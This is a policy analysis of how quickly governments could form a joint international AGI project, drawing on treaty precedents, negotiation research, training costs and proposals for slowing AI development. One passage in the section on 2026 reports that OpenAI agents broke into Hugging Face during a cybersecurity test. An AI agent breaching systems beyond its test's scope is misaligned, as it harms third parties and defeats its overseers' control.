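Ratification can take longer than the negotiation. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, examined 61 environmental treaties and found that European states took an average of 4.2 years to become bound by a treaty after its text was adopted. The average was 2.5 years for treaties on air pollution and the ozone layer, and 5.2 years for those on river and sea pollution. An earlier study by Bertram Spector, which Korula cites, found an average of 5.8 years for 33 agreements.

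Adding Korula's average to Moser and Rose's 28 months gives six and a half years, or mid-2033 for a project that starts in January 2027. A project with keen founders would probably take less time, because Korula's average includes countries that joined a treaty long after it had taken effect. CERN's founders ratified in 15 months, and the IAEA's statute took effect nine months after signature, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, which nevertheless uses the IAEA as an example of how slowly such bodies form.

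Temporary terms are the best-supported way to save time. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term ones. Governments may choose short terms for easy subjects, which would explain some of the difference, but there is also a good theoretical reason to expect it. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that states have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect a deal to matter for a long time. They would therefore have strong reason to hold out over permanent voting shares in a project that might build AGI.

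How long negotiations take may also depend on who makes the first proposal. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011), a study of 168 agreements, found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, negotiations on security took longer and those on other subjects were shorter. CERN, which UNESCO helped to start, fits this pattern. A medical AI laboratory might benefit from a UN sponsor, but the founders of a frontier project with obvious military uses would do better to start among themselves, as Intelsat's founders did.

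### The projects that never formed

The table includes only projects that eventually got an agreement, so it omits the Baruch Plan, which never got one and therefore has no set-up time. Most studies of how long treaties take have the same flaw. Moser and Rose included only signed deals, and Korula left out the Law of the Sea convention, which governments had adopted in 1982 but which still wasn't in force ten years later.

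In *Choosing not to conclude*, Konken (2021) tried to correct this by finding every trade negotiation that the US or Canada began between 1980 and 2020. About 46% failed. The failed talks lasted 37 months on average and involved about ten parties, compared with 22 months and three parties for the others. A sample of signed agreements therefore makes negotiations look faster and more likely to succeed than they are. Konken counts talks as failed after 18 months without a meeting if the parties have no plan to meet in the following year. This rule could occasionally count talks as failed too soon, since Canada once resumed talks with a group of European countries after a six-year pause and reached a deal.

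If an AI project faced the same 46% risk of failure, unrelated to its speed, the two-year project's chance in the illustration would fall from 67% to 36%. Trade may be a poor guide, though. Konken argues that governments have become more willing to abandon trade talks because tariffs are already low and governments have other agreements to rely on. Governments that feared being left without advanced AI might try harder to reach an agreement.

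A narrower project would probably be less likely to fail. Konken and Lee (2021), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, found that a third of American and Canadian talks on investment treaties had failed, compared with half of those on trade agreements, which usually cover more subjects. When talks fail, a deal with fewer members is sometimes still possible. Canada negotiated with four Central American countries for 113 months, gave up, and then made a deal with Honduras alone.

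Changes of leader are another common cause of failure. France is due to elect a new president in April 2027 and the US in November 2028. Even at the faster Intelsat pace, a project that began in January 2027 would not be ready for signature until January 2029, the month the next American president takes office.

Signing a treaty doesn't always bring it into force, either. According to the Union of International Associations, only 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General had entered into force by June 1968. Some of the other 41 may just have needed more time, which an AI project might not have.

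### Which dates should count?

The table's date of October 2031 for a full treaty assumes that the project takes as long as CERN did from its first proposal. Counting from Italy's pledge instead would move the date to October 2030, and counting from the first intergovernmental negotiations would move it to October 2029. Italy's pledge is the fairest comparison with a government commitment. Researchers have been proposing joint AI projects since at least 2019, so if the count for CERN starts at the first proposal, the count for AI should also have started years ago.

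The choice of finishing date matters even more. A body that studies safety might count as set up once it legally exists, but a project that has to build the best model would not. CERN took eight years and eleven months to get from Italy's pledge to the world's most powerful accelerator. Intelsat took eight years and two months to get from Kennedy's promise to global coverage. At either pace, an AI project that began in January 2027 would reach the frontier in 2035. Of the forecasters in the table, only Erdil thinks there would probably still be time.

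Rented chips could shorten this considerably, but a project that had provisional terms by March 2028 would still have only about nine months to catch up before the end of 2028, around when Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers. Todd finds that most people have underestimated AI progress, so the project may have even less time.

The illustration also assumes that AI progress has no effect on the speed of negotiations, which is unlikely. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two years away on average, if progress is rapid, or eight, if it is slow. If rapid progress frightens governments into setting up the project in two years, and slow progress lets them take eight, the project has a 50% chance either way. If rapid progress instead makes them distrust each other and take eight years, while slow progress lets them agree in two, the chance is 20% with rapid progress and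 80% with slow. Both scenarios average 50%, but someone who wants a joint project mainly because AGI may be near should care most about rapid progress, where the chance is 50% in the first scenario and only 20% in the second.

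## Does faster AI progress make agreement harder or easier?

Faster AI progress could frighten governments into a joint project, or make them too suspicious of one another to agree on one. In 2026 it led many to seek agreements, mostly on safety rules. None of the main global initiatives that autumn would have governments build AI together.

### Governments may change their minds during the talks

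In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025), Anton Leicht argues that governments are very unlikely to reach a major agreement on AI before very powerful systems exist. He was partly replying to Forethought's Intelsat study, published the same month.

Leicht argues that the subject of the talks would change while governments negotiated. Talks that began with deepfakes, copyright and jobs might end up being about weapons. Officials make concessions based on the risks and benefits they can see at the time. If AI then becomes much more capable, their governments' concerns change and the earlier concessions stop making sense.

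His example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 as a fairly technical product safety law. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, politicians began to see AI as a matter of economic policy and, to some extent, security, and voters started to care about it. Ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers, and they had little reason to trust deals that the advisers had made with other priorities in mind. According to Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the rules for the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

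The act nearly failed but became law in August 2024, so it is better evidence that a change of mind delays and weakens an agreement than that it prevents one. However, the EU has a permanent staff and parliament to keep a bill moving, and its members can outvote a reluctant government, whereas a government negotiating a joint AI project could leave the talks.

A project could protect its negotiations from being wrecked by a surprising new model if it settled less at the start, as CERN's founders did with their provisional council. The project would then already exist when the model appeared, and its members could change its plans. Starting this early would be harder for a project that had to fix permanent voting shares first.

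Leicht also thinks governments disagree too much about how important AI is. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a framework that sorted countries into three tiers and let only the top tier import unlimited advanced chips from the US. It put India in the second tier and split EU countries between the top two. Leicht would have expected furious bargaining from governments that understood what was at stake, but there was very little.

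That was a fair description of early 2025. He also predicted that a "wake-up call" would become less likely as officials got used to AI progress, which looks wrong after the events of 2026. But governments that become alarmed at different times, or by different dangers, could still find it hard to agree.

### What would the US get out of it?

American companies build most frontier models, and the US controls much of the supply of compute. Washington could change how these companies behave by passing a law, without asking any other country. Leicht thinks it therefore needs little from other countries on AI. It might want other things, such as factories, military bases or help with export controls, but it could get those through separate deals with each ally. Chatham House also says the US has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty, but its argument follows Leicht's so closely that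 it adds little independent support.

This argument works better against a regulatory treaty than against a joint project. The US can regulate its own companies by law, but it can't require the Dutch firm ASML to build more chipmaking machines. A joint project would have to offer the US something it can't get through its own laws, such as more of these machines.

A growing lead would make the US harder to persuade, because it could get better terms from its partners by waiting. In the Intelsat talks, the US expected its lead to narrow, so it had no such reason to wait.

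The companies hold the lead in AI, though, and the US government doesn't control them. A president who worried about their power might want a public project for that reason alone. But a purely American project would give the president more control than a joint one, so this is more an argument for government involvement than for sharing the project with allies.

### Will a training run cost $1 trillion?

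Governments that delay may be unable to afford a project if MacAskill is right to expect a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade. His figure is nearly twice the $527 billion that the biggest cloud companies were expected to invest in total in 2026, according to industry estimates cited by Chatham House. It is also ten times what OpenAI's chief executive has projected for a future run.

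Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations in training. Renting enough Nvidia H100 chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140–210 million, assuming each chip costs $2–3 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. Without adjusting for inflation, that is close to the $200 million Intelsat's founders expected to spend.

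The rental bill leaves out salaries, failed runs and the experiments used to find the right methods. The largest models may also have cost more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models. He guesses that a larger one, whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Training it would cost $2–3 billion at the same prices.

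Whether spending could rise from there to MacAskill's figure by 2030 depends on what the $1 trillion covers, which he doesn't explain.

- **The run alone.** Spending would have to grow seven- or eightfold every year, which is very unlikely.
- **The whole data centre.** If its chips last five years, a three-month run uses up a twentieth of their life, worth $50 billion. Spending on runs would have to grow between two-and-a-half and threefold a year, which is fast but possible.

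Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and says growth could slow after 2027 if companies stop lengthening them. Companies could use more chips instead.

A joint project might not need to match the largest training run, because better methods can make up for a weaker start. Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model at the first stage, but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of overall capability, at 149 against 137. The tests used different settings, so the exact gap is uncertain.

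The greater obstacle for a latecomer may be finding out what those methods are. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, so it would be unlikely to give its methods to a new competitor without getting something in return.

Even a latecomer that learned the methods might benefit less from them. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A project with few chips might test such a technique, see almost no benefit and wrongly drop it.

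So a project would probably need less than $1 trillion to get started, at least if it accepted being slightly behind. Money will still be a problem, but a parliament could more easily approve several billion dollars than a trillion.

If training took less compute, a monopoly would also be harder to enforce. MacAskill's draft treaty would let members train models freely up to 10²⁷ operations, over ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used. Someone could therefore build a frontier model outside the project without breaking the treaty. The draft allows the project to change the limit, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic recommends 10²⁵ as the threshold for regulating large developers. But a lower limit would cover more developers, so governments would have to inspect more people and persuade more governments.

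### What could frightened allies offer or threaten?

MacAskill thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was near. A country outside the leading project might then fear losing all power over its future, so it would offer more to join and threaten more if shut out. Forethought's note considers two situations. In the first, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet. In the second, they take an intelligence explosion seriously and think AI algorithms might become 100,000 times as efficient within a year. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second situation, but in January 2026 he thought the first situation was more likely to occur.

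His plan asks fairly little of the US, which would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. In return, allies would offer:

- **Money.** This would matter a lot for a $1 trillion run. At $3 billion, the US wouldn't need help.
- **Researchers.** Many foreign researchers already work for American companies. MacAskill thinks they may become reluctant if the result would leave the US wholly dominant, and that a joint project would also recruit Americans who dislike the idea of a purely national one.
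- **Chips.** Allies could put the project first in the queue for the best chips, help expand production and refuse to supply hostile countries.
- **Checks on power.** A joint project would make it harder for any one person or government to misuse AGI. Many Americans might value this, but a president who wanted a free hand wouldn't.

Chips are the most valuable thing allies can offer, but the US may be able to get them without giving allies a say over AGI. It already leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain for chips and AI, which Chatham House describes as an exchange of economic benefits between countries with useful capabilities. If allies promise reliable supplies through Pax Silica without asking for a say over AGI, they will have given away their best inducement. Chatham House notes that Leicht sees such partnerships as a possible basis for a stronger coalition, so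 they might also lead to a joint project later.

Allies could also threaten the US, though most of the threats on MacAskill's list are weak.

| Threat | Who could make it | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Stop supplying chips or memory | Taiwan, South Korea | It would hurt quickly, but both rely on American military protection |
| Stop supplying chipmaking machines | The Netherlands | Credible over several years, because factories can keep using the machines they have |
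| Supply China instead | Any of these | Very unlikely unless relations with the US had already collapsed |
| Ban citizens from American AI projects | Any ally | Hard to enforce on people who live in the US |
| Close markets to American AI | The EU, Japan | Possible, but their own companies would lose useful tools |
| Build a rival project | A group of democracies | More credible if AGI is ten years away than if it is two |
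| Attack data centres or start a war | China or Russia | Not credible from allies, and extremely dangerous from anyone |

Short timelines make governments more willing to use these threats but leave less time for the threats to work. A Dutch ban on new chipmaking machines would barely affect the supply of chips for a training run next year. A Taiwanese ban on chips would affect it, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. South Korea is in the group, and its companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, so it may be the founding member best placed to make a threat that works quickly.

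The US could retaliate too. Allies buy American weapons, use American cloud services and get most of their frontier AI from American companies. Leicht thinks middle powers (wealthy or technically important states other than the US and China) would fear losing access to American compute and models. He adds that the US might see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up.

MacAskill replies that the threats needn't be very credible, because the US would be giving up so little. This is reasonable for ordinary decisions but less so for major ones. He also wants every founding government to have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the US. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. American generals would surely see this as a large concession.

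Smaller democracies would have more bargaining power if they formed a coalition before approaching the US, as MacAskill recommends. European governments did this successfully in the Intelsat talks. But forming a coalition would add another negotiation before the main one, so the smaller democracies would need to start early.

### Uncertainty about who will win

Governments might also agree because none of them knows who would win a race. A deal would then act as insurance against losing.

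Suppose two rivals are competing for AI worth 100 units, and racing would destroy 20 of them through accidents and duplicated spending. If both think the leader has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80, the leader expects 56 units from racing and the other side expects 24. Both can do better by agreeing to split the full 100, for example with 66 for the leader and 34 for the other side.

But if each side believes it has a 70% chance, each will demand at least 56 units, or 112 in total, when only 100 are available. In this example, agreement becomes impossible once both sides rate their own chances above 62.5%. Uncertainty therefore helps only if it makes both sides less confident. General Groves was uncertain about the Soviet bomb too, but he was confident of the American lead and compared Soviet industry to an oxcart.

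Faster progress could make agreement harder or easier. Companies keep their best evidence secret, so each government could easily overestimate its own chances of winning a race. But a serious accident might convince both governments that racing is more dangerous than they thought. If racing destroyed 40 units instead of 20, a deal would remain possible until both sides rated their chances of winning above about 83%.

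The example assumes that the winner would keep its promise to share, but a country with AGI might not need to. This is the best argument for MacAskill's kill switches, which would give the other founders some protection that doesn't depend on American goodwill.

### Agreements made under pressure

Leicht thinks governments will cooperate on AI only after something has gone wrong, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one of his examples. The First World War had been over for more than three years, but the victors were still racing to build warships. Good arguments against the race hadn't stopped it, but then Britain found it could no longer afford to compete, and the US had little need for a larger navy. The conference opened in November 1921, and five countries signed the treaty less than three months later.

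A costly AI race could bring the leaders together in the same way, but this is less likely if frontier models stay as cheap as Kaplan's figures suggest. The treaty was also much simpler than a joint project. It limited battleships and aircraft carriers, which are hard to hide, and each country kept its own navy. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies built more of them.

The UN Charter is a more encouraging precedent, because it created a large permanent organisation during a crisis. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, give the main dates:

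- **30 October 1943.** The US, the Soviet Union, Britain and China commit to creating a general international organisation.
- **August–October 1944.** The four agree on a first draft at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington.
- **25 April 1945.** The San Francisco conference opens.
- **26 June 1945.** Fifty countries sign the Charter.
- **24 October 1945.** It enters into force.

The process took just under two years from the first commitment. A joint AI project that started in January 2027 and moved equally fast would have a full treaty in force by January 2029, almost three years sooner than at CERN's pace.

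The two years leave out much of the preparation. The State Department began planning in 1939 and set up a special committee in early 1942, which met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943 an American draft already contained a small council with vetoes for the four powers, an assembly of all members and an international court. Only a few details were left to settle at the San Francisco conference, where the four powers could block any amendment from the smaller countries.

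American officials also prepared for ratification. The Senate had kept the US out of the League of Nations after World War I, so Roosevelt brought Republicans into the planning early. The State Department ran its first major publicity campaign, and by April 1945, 94% of Americans knew about the coming conference. The Senate approved the Charter about a month after the signing. If a joint AI project needed a treaty, the Senate would have to approve it by the same two-thirds majority.

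The Charter also survived the sort of shock that Leicht expects to undo agreements. The US dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, after the Charter was signed but before the Soviet Union and many other countries had ratified it, and they ratified it anyway. But the bomb made new agreements harder. Six months after the Charter took effect, the UN was preparing for talks on the Baruch Plan, and the plan never got beyond those talks. This suggests that it is better to sign an agreement before such a shock than to start negotiating after it.

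But the UN succeeded least where it most resembled a joint AI project. Although governments accepted a common forum and a set of rules, they wouldn't share control of their most powerful weapons. The UN's founders expected members to provide troops for a serious UN military force, under a Military Staff Committee. The Cold War made this impossible, and the committee was effectively defunct by 1948.

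Both Leicht and MacAskill conclude that people should write proposals before a crisis makes governments want them, and the Charter's history supports this. They disagree about what to write. Leicht wants short, separate measures that exhausted leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting. He points to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won Russian and Chinese support, though it didn't last. MacAskill has drafted a treaty for a complete international project. Forethought has also proposed a convention that would begin with a one-month American pause in frontier development once AI reached certain thresholds.

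A crisis meeting could probably adopt Leicht's measures more easily. It probably wouldn't approve a new laboratory, but it could approve a small planning body with a budget and a deadline if someone had already drafted the text.

### What governments did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such an alarming event might have started serious talks about joint development.

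The incident led more naturally to questions about testing and regulation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules did not cover it because of their threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to 凤凰网. Lowering the threshold would fix that much faster than an international laboratory could.

Several diplomatic initiatives followed that autumn, though it is hard to tell how much the break-in contributed to each.

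Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

Two weeks later, after a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that AI was changing economies and security faster than institutions could adapt, according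 to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A year would be very quick for a UN agreement. Trade agreements between much smaller groups of countries take 28 months on average, and the UN has no equivalent of the American draft that was ready before the San Francisco conference. The UN could still produce a general declaration within a year.

Britain is seeking a global AI agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the US and China. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue one, with Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 30 November he was calling it the Manchester Compact, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four aims. People should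 be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve the public good and be kept away from bad actors.

Burnham's speech is a useful test of MacAskill's argument because Burnham takes fast progress seriously. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this "a dangerous tipping point". He offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models, and asked companies to cooperate with it. He didn't ask for a share in an American project or threaten to build a rival one.

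Britain may be a poor test of the threats, since it has much less control over chip supplies than the Netherlands or South Korea. It also has good relations with the leading companies, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. A government that expected to be shut out might be more aggressive.

So far, Leicht has been right that governments would react to events with fairly narrow proposals. But the fear of losing control of AI has been more visible than the fear of exclusion, and it leads governments towards inspections and shared standards. None of these proposals would create a development project. The closest is a proposal from the Barbados summit for regional pools of chips, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropists, to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

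## Could slowing AI development buy enough time?

Governments could gain time to set up a joint project by slowing AI development, but a lasting slowdown needs its own international agreement, which also takes time to reach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The US could therefore pause alone for only a few months without losing its lead, whereas Intelsat's interim agreement took two years.

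| Proposal | What would stop | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait (adopted by Anthropic) | Using a new frontier model to help build its successors | Two to five weeks |
| One-month convention | Frontier development in the US and in countries that want to attend | One month, unless extended |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Using a new frontier model to help build its successors | Two to five months |
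| 15% cap on compute for improving AI | Most research on making models more capable | About a year |
| Halt led by the US and China | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Potentially decades |

### Waiting periods and a cap on compute

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make a company wait after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

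If a company had to wait 60 days before using each new model, it could keep doing research with its previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this policy in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. It delayed superintelligence by only about four months. The delay is longer than 60 days presumably because each new generation has to wait in turn.

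The AI Futures Project's own estimate is similar, though it uses much the same model and so adds little independent support. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

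Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between this wait and Amodei's own recommendation to commercial pressure. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well hurt Anthropic, but its research continues in the meantime, so in Lifland's model dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later.

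Amodei wants time mainly for safety research, not diplomacy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he hoped that slowing down might add "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels. His waiting period would add far less than that by itself.

Limiting the compute used for capabilities research could gain more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then move compute from improving their models to serving customers and studying safety. In one example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that year to arrange something more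 durable.

Suppose a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, and governments start work on a joint project in January 2027. At Intelsat's faster pace, they would sign interim terms in January 2029. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the AI until about the end of February 2028, which is still more than ten months too early. The cap would delay it until the end of 2028, which is almost late enough. But the cap would have to start next month, and signing an agreement wouldn't give the project a frontier model.

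### MacAskill's one-month convention

In another Forethought note, MacAskill proposes a pause specifically for diplomacy. The US would promise to stop frontier AI development for a month once an intelligence explosion seemed to be starting. A panel of experts would decide when that point had been reached, guided by AI benchmarks, investment and economic data.

During the month, governments would draft treaties on AI and on other issues that very fast technological progress might raise, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing models. The US would probably still make the final decisions.

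The threshold has to come before AI is seriously dangerous and before one country is far more powerful than the rest, so that other countries can still make credible threats, such as refusing to supply essential equipment. But it must also come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion may be near, and for AI to be useful in the deliberations. Judging by METR's findings at Anthropic, an expert panel might already be arguing about whether to declare that the threshold has been reached.

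MacAskill considers seven objections. Six of them are about politics, enforcement or the size of the American lead:

| Objection | MacAskill's reply |
|---|---|
| The plan is a sketch and may fail once someone fills in the details, as grand plans for world government did | Narrower treaties, such as those on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer, have worked better |
| A leading US would have no reason to pause | Pausing lowers the risk of theft, supply cut-offs and attack, and American leaders may also fear the explosion |
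| Leaders who see the explosion coming will act anyway, and the others won't pause | Advocates can persuade more leaders to take it seriously |
| The US will soon be strong enough to ignore the treaties | It may choose to comply, or the treaties could require an international collaboration to do any further development |
| A month may be too long if the leader is only a few months ahead | The lead will probably be long enough, but the plan could fail here |
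| Other countries get an extra month to steal models | They should gain more by joining the talks |

The remaining objection is that the convention helps only if AI progress accelerates at a medium speed. An explosion that takes days or weeks could be well under way before the delegates arrive, and ordinary politics can deal with one that takes many years. MacAskill expects it to take several months or a few years, and thinks days or weeks very unlikely. He suggests that governments could agree beforehand to pause as soon as AI reaches the threshold, which would help if progress were fast. Calling the convention would do little harm if progress turned out to be slow.

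Even at medium speed, a month is very little time to write several treaties. The San Francisco conference on the UN Charter took two months, even though its delegates already had a nearly complete draft. MacAskill would let the convention run longer if necessary, but the US might be less willing to extend the pause than to begin it.

### A halt led by the US and China

Scher and colleagues would stop progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. People could keep using existing AI. The main terms are:

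- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
- **Research.** Members would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, among other methods.
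- **Enforcement.** Members would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger action to disrupt a forbidden project.

The training limit is low even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train. But a limit on training wouldn't be enough by itself. The proposal cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a legal run could match one 100 times larger today, so the draft also bans some research.

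The US would have to give up its lead, stop its companies from training better models and accept outside checks on its data centres. China would have to accept the same limits and checks while it was still behind. Both would also have to press other countries to comply. In return, they would start as the only two members of the agreement's governing council. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections might leak secrets and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree. They therefore suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

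A ten-year halt would give a joint project more time than CERN needed to build the world's most powerful accelerator. The project might also help end the halt, since the draft lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions. But agreeing to a halt would probably be harder for the US and China than setting up a laboratory would be for a group of allies. If governments wait for a halt before starting the project, they could easily fail to get either one.

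Lifland proposes that the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and negotiate afterwards. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, this would give negotiators about six months, a quarter of the time Intelsat took.

### What governments could prepare beforehand

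A short pause could still be enough if governments used it only to finish an agreement. Formal talks on Intelsat's interim terms took less than three months, after negotiators had done much of the work informally. A pause of 60 to 90 days might allow enough time for similar talks, while a month would be enough only to settle a few disputes and sign.

The founders would therefore need to agree on nearly all of the text before the pause, including who could join and how they would vote. CERN's members took 15 months to ratify a permanent treaty, so the founders should also agree on interim terms that take effect on signature. Parliaments could approve money in advance, on condition that the agreement is signed, and the project could reserve chips and recruit its first staff.

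MacAskill points out that people often draft most of a new constitution well before the constitutional convention. A planned convention on AI would also give researchers a reason to begin early. A commenter on his note suggested that some countries might make larger concessions if they thought they would never have to honour them. That could make an early deal easier, but those countries would be the most likely to back out when AI reached the threshold.

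### Support, opposition and American law

AI company employees have also asked for preparation. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter later reached 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Legg and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They did not call for a slowdown yet, as Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

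Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Some sceptics quoted by Scientific American suspected that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause was a business strategy.

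Other critics think Amodei has offered far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The US government has already delayed some AI releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. However, holding back a release doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model in its own research, which is what Amodei's waiting period is for.

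Congress has been slower. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that were more ambitious and were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

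| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act seems the most useful for buying time, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

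Some campaigners therefore don't want to wait for Congress. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive slowdown within six to 12 months, and recommends lobbying the companies and California instead of Congress. The companies or California might provide the first few months of delay, but neither could agree a treaty with China.

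### Would a slowdown hold?

The US might have more time than Scher and colleagues think. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US's advantage comes from having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than from a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more research, extra compute can run more AI researchers, so the US could slow down and still speed up again later.

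Parrack recognises that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies split the US total equally, each would have only about 2.25 times as much as a pooled Chinese project. Export controls could also fail during a slowdown. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

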